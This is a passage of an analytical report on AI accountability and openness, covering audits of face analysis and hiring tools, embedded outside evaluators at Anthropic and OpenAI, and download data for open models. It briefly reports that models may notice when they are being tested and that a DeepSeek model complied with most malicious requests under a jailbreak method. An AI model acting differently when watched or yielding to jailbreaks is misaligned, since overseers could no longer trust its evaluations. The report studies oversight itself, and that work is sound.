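| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions of their systems within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered, still had error rates close to those the three companies had started with. This suggests that the improvement did not simply come from progress across the industry.

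A full difference-in-differences comparison would need earlier measurements of Amazon and Kairos, which nobody had taken. If they had started at 30%, the average of the three audited companies, they would have improved by about 3 points while the audited companies improved by about 22, so the effect of the audit would be about 19 points. But Amazon and Kairos might have started much higher and improved a lot without any audit.

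The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have improved its results on formal portraits of politicians without doing as well on dark or blurred pictures. A more accurate product may still be unwelcome, since many critics of face analysis object to the surveillance it makes possible.

All of these products were closed, but the researchers could test them from outside without published weights or the companies' help. The audit relied on people willing to name the companies and test the products again later.

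### New York's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers who use automated tools to screen candidates to have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 24 ÷ 40, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool. But a rejected candidate could cite the figure in a discrimination lawsuit, which gives employers a reason not to publish it.

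For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that play a substantial part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or has no tool that it covers.

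Auditors had similar difficulties. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers had to work this out among themselves.

A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that enforcement was weak. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the department.

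The fines start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500, and each day of use can count as a separate violation, so a persistent offender could owe more than half a million dollars a year. But if an employer expects nobody to check, the "avoided penalties" in Rowan's calculation are close to zero.

These studies measured whether employers published audits and whether the city enforced the law, but not whether hiring became fairer. To test that, researchers would need selection rates from before the law took effect and from employers in a similar city without such a law.

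### Do open models get more scrutiny?

Many supporters of openness expect outsiders to examine open models more closely than closed ones and to find more faults. No study appears to have tested this by following comparable open and closed models and counting the audits, faults and repairs. Dozens of safety studies have used models derived from LLaMA, which shows that researchers use open weights, but many of these studies may have used LLaMA as a convenient way to study language models in general.

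LAION, a German nonprofit, published LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images that developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 links to suspected child sexual abuse images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the list and published a new version in August 2024 without 2,236 of the links. Thiel could search the list because LAION had published it. The makers of closed image generators rarely allow such searches, so their training data could contain as many of these images without outsiders knowing.

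In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. The government had singled out Chinese models for evaluation, so the models attracted scrutiny for their origin as well as their open weights. A fair comparison of open and closed models would have to account for fame and politics as well as access.

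Openness also affects whether a fault gets fixed after it is found. The operator of a closed service can correct its model for every customer at once. LAION could correct its own list, but not the copies others had downloaded or the models they had already trained. But people who use open weights can repair a fault without waiting for the developer. A study of repairs should therefore record how many people still use the faulty version, not just whether a corrected one exists.

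#### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers who test closed models risk losing their accounts or being sued, because terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that an audit requires. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, ask companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow rules for reporting faults. The promise not to suspend accounts matters because companies rarely sue but can close an account in seconds.

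Critics might worry that criminals would pose as researchers. A company could reduce this risk by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for applicants, although this might exclude self-taught researchers. In October 2024 the US Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks. People who run open weights on their own machines don't risk losing an account, but they may still have to worry about the licence and laws on the material they generate.

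### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to announce "embedded" evaluators, people from other organisations who work inside the company and can see some of its internal records. They can audit a model even if the company never publishes its weights.

The case for having outside evaluators work inside AI companies is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can cause serious harm while its developer is still using it internally, that many risks depend on the company's own monitoring, and that a model may notice when it is being tested. Outsiders who download open weights usually get only the finished model, so they face much the same limits. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, but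 these groups did not work inside the company.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, now has "employee-like access" and will publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team has six people, who use company equipment and workspace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September, but Anthropic provided it first. In November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

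| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access to internal tools and data | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can redact them, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
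| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from one very large training run, within which METR sets its own priorities | Publishes independently, subject to redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

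NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the choice of partners. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. This work may well make the models safer, but it does little to hold the company to account.

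Apollo Research accepted an unusual condition that bars it from publishing what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a finding that only its staff can support. Apollo may disclose that the company refused to confirm something. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

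#### What the first reports changed

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it got this access. In May, METR (2026) judged that a February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The audit therefore seems to have changed a document, though not necessarily a model or a safeguard.

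The first assessment with deep access took about eleven weeks. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

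The access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company had announced that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but did not disclose how close it was to two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

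Readers can check little of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although the terms let it veto the whole document. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

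Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that missing evidence is a concern because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. When an accountant signs a company's accounts, readers know roughly which tests the accountant ran. They cannot rely on an AI evaluator's verdict in the same way, and other experts need to see the evidence to improve the methods.

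In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied by letter on December 4 that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Anthropic's reason may well be sound, but it is a form of the trade-secret argument that Cofone and Strandburg would not accept at face value. They would ask whether a smaller audience could see the evidence in confidence, and here Anthropic itself decided that a parliamentary committee could not.

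#### What would count as accountability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few people, close social ties to AI companies, and only such authority as Anthropic can take away. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings counts against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticize it. The objection about authority is stronger, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors after an unfavorable report.

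Accountability requires questions, judgement and consequences, and embedded evaluators mainly help with the first two. To show that they also help with consequences, a company could publish its answer to each finding, with a date for any repair, and let the evaluators test the result and report on it, as Raji and Buolamwini did with face analysis. The evidence would be especially strong if a company delayed a release or changed its training because of a finding it had disputed.

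Even then, the company might have found and fixed the same faults on its own. If it had 20 safeguards, it could pick ten at random for the evaluators to examine first. After six months, another team that did not know which ten had been picked could try to break through all 20. If those ten held up clearly better than the rest, the evaluators probably made a difference.

A test like this would measure safety improvements, but not whether anyone could have forced the company to make them. To assess that, researchers would have to examine cases where the company and its evaluators disagreed, and find out whether a regulator or court could see the full evidence, order a repair and keep the evaluators in place during the repair.

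## Who uses and adapts open models: evidence from downloads and cases

A company that answers to outside auditors can still decide alone what its model is for and who may use it. Many supporters of openness want to change that too. They expect open release to let more people help build AI, free users from dependence on their suppliers, and give small groups tools that no company would make for them.

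| Intended effect | What would count as success | Available data |
|---|---|---|
| Wider participation | People outside the large companies build or adapt models that others go on using | Downloads and adapted models, by developer |
| Independence from suppliers | Users can carry on if a supplier raises prices, changes its terms or withdraws a model | Surveys of software developers; records of which research relies on closed models |
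| Service to neglected groups | People get a useful tool that the market would not have provided, and keep control of what they contributed to it | Individual cases |

The most data is available on participation, because Hugging Face records every download. Much less is available on independence, especially over the long term that Giandana Gigena has in mind.

### Mozilla's check of sixteen releases

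Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for openness, published its first report on the state of open source AI in July 2026 and a revised edition in September. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, introduces the report by recalling how an open community stopped one company from owning "the front door to the web", and he sees the same struggle in AI. But the report also contains findings that are awkward for Mozilla's cause.

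None of the sixteen releases Mozilla checked came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source AI Definition asks for, so their users can adapt them but not rebuild them. Mozilla picked well-known releases, so other models may still include the recipe. The ten criteria printed next to the results come from the Open Source Initiative's older definition for software, which does not mention training data, so a release could meet all ten and still lack the recipe.

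The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reports in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that five of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence.

### Price, delay and dependence

Mozilla's report says that on September 1, 2026, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index of test results, at 60% of the price. Elsewhere it puts an open model two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. If both figures refer to the same open model, the closed leader must cost half as much as Fable 5, so the saving depends heavily on which closed model a buyer would otherwise choose. The index is an average, and the gaps on some individual tests are large. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

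Mozilla estimates that open models take about four months to match closed ones. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report puts the lag at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes. People who rely on open models therefore give up much less than they did two years ago.

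A company can pay little for an AI model and still depend on its provider. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats price and openness separately in a formal model. A company that builds a product on someone else's AI earns θ per unit of use and pays a fee of *w*, so it keeps θ − *w*. Openness lowers the company's cost of adapting the AI. A closed model with a low fee can be more profitable even though the company has little control over it.

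Lower prices also seem to increase use only slightly. *State of AI* (2026) analyses 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This compares different models, and companies can charge more for good ones, so it does not show what would happen if a company cut the price of one model.

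Mozilla also surveyed software developers. Of those using AI models, 79% used open ones and 71% closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production (use in a finished product or service) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to the tools for running open models rather than the models. The most common complaint was the cost of computing (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%), while 17% said that performance was not good enough. Mozilla reasonably discounts cost as the reason developers gave up on open models, because those who gave up mentioned it about as often as those who stayed. Those who gave up differed in having trouble with day-to-day operation.

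Another way to measure dependence is to record which models scientific papers use. Research that uses a closed model becomes hard to repeat once the company withdraws the model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) records whether each paper used at least one closed model from the three major providers and whether it used at least one with open weights. It also collects the dates on which providers shut models down. A paper counts once for each type, so a benchmark study of 50 models does not outweigh a medical study that uses one. However, a paper whose main result depends on a closed model counts the same as one that mentions it in a side comparison.

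### How concentrated are downloads?

If a few developers supply nearly everything that people download, open release has widened access but perhaps not participation. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of suppliers' squared market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small suppliers.

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, provide suitable figures. They tracked downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models from Hugging Face, and grouped them by where the developer has its headquarters. By March 2025, US developers had 52% of all downloads since November 2023, Chinese developers 29% and European developers 19%. The HHI is therefore 0.52² + 0.29² + 0.19² = 0.39. The same calculation for the following year gives:

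| Developer's region | Total by March 2025 | Total by March 2026 | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million (29%) | 1,150 million (56%) | 1,053 million (62%) |
| United States | 177 million (52%) | 723 million (36%) | 546 million (32%) |
| Europe | 65 million (19%) | 163 million (8%) | 98 million (6%) |
| **HHI** | **0.39** | **0.45** | **0.49** |

With three regions, the lowest possible value is 0.33, which occurs when all have equal shares. A value of 0.49 is about what two regions with equal shares would produce. The last column is the best guide to current conditions, because running totals include downloads from years ago. The index also doesn't show which region leads. It would stay the same if the US and China swapped shares, though that change might matter a great deal to a European ministry worried about its suppliers.

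*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of models, using Hugging Face's internal records of 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face. Until late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together made up 40% to 60% of downloads. Then the open image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of people began to publish add-ons for it, such as artistic styles. Models from companies fell from about 70% of downloads before 2023 to 37% in 2025, while models from users with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%. Downloads became less concentrated across models, developers and countries, but concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models spread.

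This is the best evidence that openness has widened participation, but much of the new activity is reuse of existing models. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) distinguishes reuse after release from a language model's initial training and later refinement. In Longpre and colleagues' data, three groups that mostly convert or compress other people's models received over 22% of recent downloads. Their work is valuable because it makes large models usable on ordinary computers, but it depends on others to train the models first.

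Longpre and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all participants. If ten of a website's 100 developers share all the downloads equally and the other 90 get none, the HHI is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, which suggests healthy competition, while the Gini coefficient is 0.9, which suggests extreme inequality. If the 90 closed their accounts, the Gini coefficient would fall to 0, although nothing would change for people who use the models. The HHI is therefore more informative about dependence on leading suppliers on a site where anyone can upload an experiment.

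#### Why the studies disagree about Qwen

Qwen had 4.6% of downloads in the year to August 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues' ranking. Lambert and Brand report that in February 2026 Qwen had 153.6 million downloads and the next eight large developers had 71.2 million combined, which gives Qwen 68% of the total for the nine.

Qwen grew quickly between those dates, but the methods also differ. Lambert and Brand count only language models, and count every request for a file. Longpre and colleagues include image, speech and other models, and count one download per user per day. Their ranking also appears to credit a converted copy of a Qwen model to whoever converted it, though in other analyses they credit the original developer. Crediting the converter is better for studying who takes part, while crediting the original developer is better for studying whose models people rely on.

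Summaries can introduce errors. Hugging Face wrote in March 2026 that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. In the apparent source, a study by Longpre and colleagues, 49.6% is the combined share of the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week.

Downloads are very uneven. In the first seven months of 2026, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer survey. But a model can succeed with few downloads. A speech model for a language with a few thousand speakers could serve all of them and still rank near the bottom.

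### What download counts leave out

Software makes many of the downloads. A small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns text into numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but only 5,156 likes, 华尔街见闻 reports. None of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 came out that year, and 13 date from 2022. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automatic tests keep fetching an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. They therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This excludes many automatic downloads, but also downloads by any clinic or school still using a model from 2022. Automatic downloads also affect the experiment in which Liang and colleagues used download counts to test whether better model cards help.

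Downloads can also understate use, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and by January handled 27% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, without a matching number of downloads. Meta's Llama models had the second-highest total of downloads, yet had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August 2025. Lambert and Brand say that all the available usage data correlates strongly with downloads. That may hold for the broad shift from US to Chinese models, but these two cases show that downloads can be a very poor guide to the use of a single developer's models. Longpre and colleagues found OpenRouter's selection of models and user base limited, so its data is not a neutral measure either.

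Download counts also don't show whether anyone kept using the model. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. By then, some users have given up, others have switched to a newer model, and a few have a working product and no reason to return to the page. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) therefore examines Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people publish applications. Only a small minority of models are linked to any application, and a few models have most of the links. Models whose pages clearly stated a task, software library and licence were more likely to be linked to an application. These links are closer to a measure of real use than downloads are, but they leave out everything that companies and public bodies run privately.

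People may also stay involved while changing models. *Open AI in the Wild* studied an online forum whose members put much of their effort into programs that work with successive generations of models. Their skills and tools remain useful after people stop using a particular model, a kind of independence that statistics on individual models would not show.

Counts of adapted models have problems too. In August 2026 Hugging Face listed 151,448 models derived from Qwen, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to the Chinese state media report *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026). Hugging Face's count leaves out other websites, such as China's ModelScope, and relies on developers to state which model they started from. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field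 missing or wrong. Even a perfect count would give a compressed copy, which takes minutes to make, the same weight as a model that somebody spent a year teaching a new language.

The biggest omission in these studies is the people who benefit. Downloads "by country" are grouped by the country of the model's developer, so we can't tell from China's 62% where the users were. Mozilla's survey does cover users, and according to UC Today, it found that 89% of developers in Greater China and East Asia had adopted open models, compared with 70% in Western Europe. But its respondents were software developers, and most people whom open AI is supposed to help are not. To find out whether those people benefit, someone would have to ask them, as with the fictional dialect model.

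### Three cases of local adaptation

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, builds speech models for te reo Māori, the country's indigenous language, even though the language has almost no commercial market. Some of the funding comes from government research grants. According to Mozilla, Te Hiku Media's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The broadcaster also does the technical work, so the people who control the data and maintain the models are close to the speakers. The project clearly succeeds in giving these communities control, but Mozilla gives no figures on how many people use the models or what they use them for.

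This is less clearly a success for *openness*, because the community keeps control by restricting access. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Core Considerations for Exploring AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a discussion paper written with UNICEF, explains that open datasets in indigenous languages can prolong exploitation, because outsiders often have far more money and computing power to build products from them than the speakers do. Yet at the time of the paper, the alliance recognised an AI system as a digital public good only if its training data carried an open licence. Te Hiku's models would have failed that test because their training data is restricted to protect the speakers. Most scorecards would also give them lower marks for this restriction.

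Switzerland took the opposite approach to data. The public consortium behind Apertus trained the model on public supercomputers and released the training data along with everything else. Taxpayers funded the model, and the consortium is responsible for the next version. If the consortium stopped, anyone with enough computing power could take over, which is the strongest form of independence among the three cases. Apertus has also done well in assessments of its documentation. However, these are all properties of the release. Finding out whether Switzerland has become less dependent on foreign suppliers would require counting the hospitals, schools and government offices that use Apertus for work they would otherwise have given to a US or Chinese model.

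Mozilla's other example is a model that East African farmers use to identify diseases of cassava plants from the look of a leaf. It is small enough to run on the phone itself, so it needs no mobile signal. Farmers can therefore keep using it if the developer goes out of business, but plant diseases change and farmers cannot retrain the model. Mozilla does not report who pays for updates, who owns the farmers' photographs, or whether harvests have improved.

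All three cases come from the introduction to a report by an organisation that wants openness to succeed, so they show that local groups can build useful AI outside the large companies, but not how often such efforts work. It is also uncertain whether each case depended on open release, since a well-funded university could train a small plant-disease model without anyone else's weights.

### Does open release spread power or concentrate it?

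David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that open release can strengthen the largest companies. Few organisations have the data, labour and computing power to train a large model, and publishing the weights does not give them these resources. Outsiders find faults, build add-ons and train their staff on the company's technology, often without pay. The company can use their improvements in its own products, and everyone else's work comes to depend on decisions it makes alone.

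In the first seven months of 2026, most open models with over 100 billion weights from US developers were adapted or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. The two US companies that published the most models were Nvidia and AMD, which make processors. Hugging Face believes they tune these models to show off their own chips. A chip maker can give models away and still profit if people buy its processors to run them.

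Revenue figures are harder to interpret. Mozilla estimated in July that open models handled about a third of AI use but earned only 4% of the revenue. Widder and colleagues' claim that openness enriches large companies concerns indirect gains, such as sales of cloud services, which the 4% would not include. Low revenue can also mean that users are saving money, which is what many of them wanted.

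The history of downloads is the best argument against the claim that open models make developers dependent on the companies that release them. Models from the French company Mistral were the base for 57% of newly adapted models in December 2023. Meta's share reached 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11% by February 2026, when Qwen had 69%, according to Lambert and Brand. Developers who had built on Mistral or Llama evidently did not find it very hard to leave, which suggests that giving away weights does little to lock people in. We can't fairly compare this with closed models, because nobody can count adaptations of them in the same way.

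Smaller groups have also gained abilities they could not have paid for. A hobbyist can adapt a model that cost millions of dollars to train. *Beyond the Binary* mentions a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America to AI projects on GitHub in 2024, which GitHub links indirectly to the availability of open tools. Closed chatbots that help people write code could have had the same effect. *Beyond the Binary* also acknowledges that specific studies of the economic benefits of open models are scarce.

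The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of power. Open weights have let many more people run and change existing models, and the data on unaffiliated developers support this. But the few organisations that can afford to train the next large model still decide what it will be able to do and whether to publish it. Widder and colleagues are right about that, although the company everyone depends on has changed every year or two.

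The importance of this remaining dependence should become clearer when a leading developer changes its terms. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla lists as the first price rise for an open model. Its customers could move to another company that hosts the same weights or run them on their own machines, and OpenRouter's records could show how many did. Customers of a closed model would have had to pay the higher price or switch to a different model. If Alibaba stopped publishing new Qwen models, existing copies would fall behind newer models within months.

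Some governments do not want to take that risk. South Korea named five companies in 2025 to build competitive domestic models, and three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once in February 2026. Even so, South Korea has not tried to do everything alone, despite being a rich country with its own developers. In March 2026 it announced a data centre partnership with Reflection AI, a US start-up.
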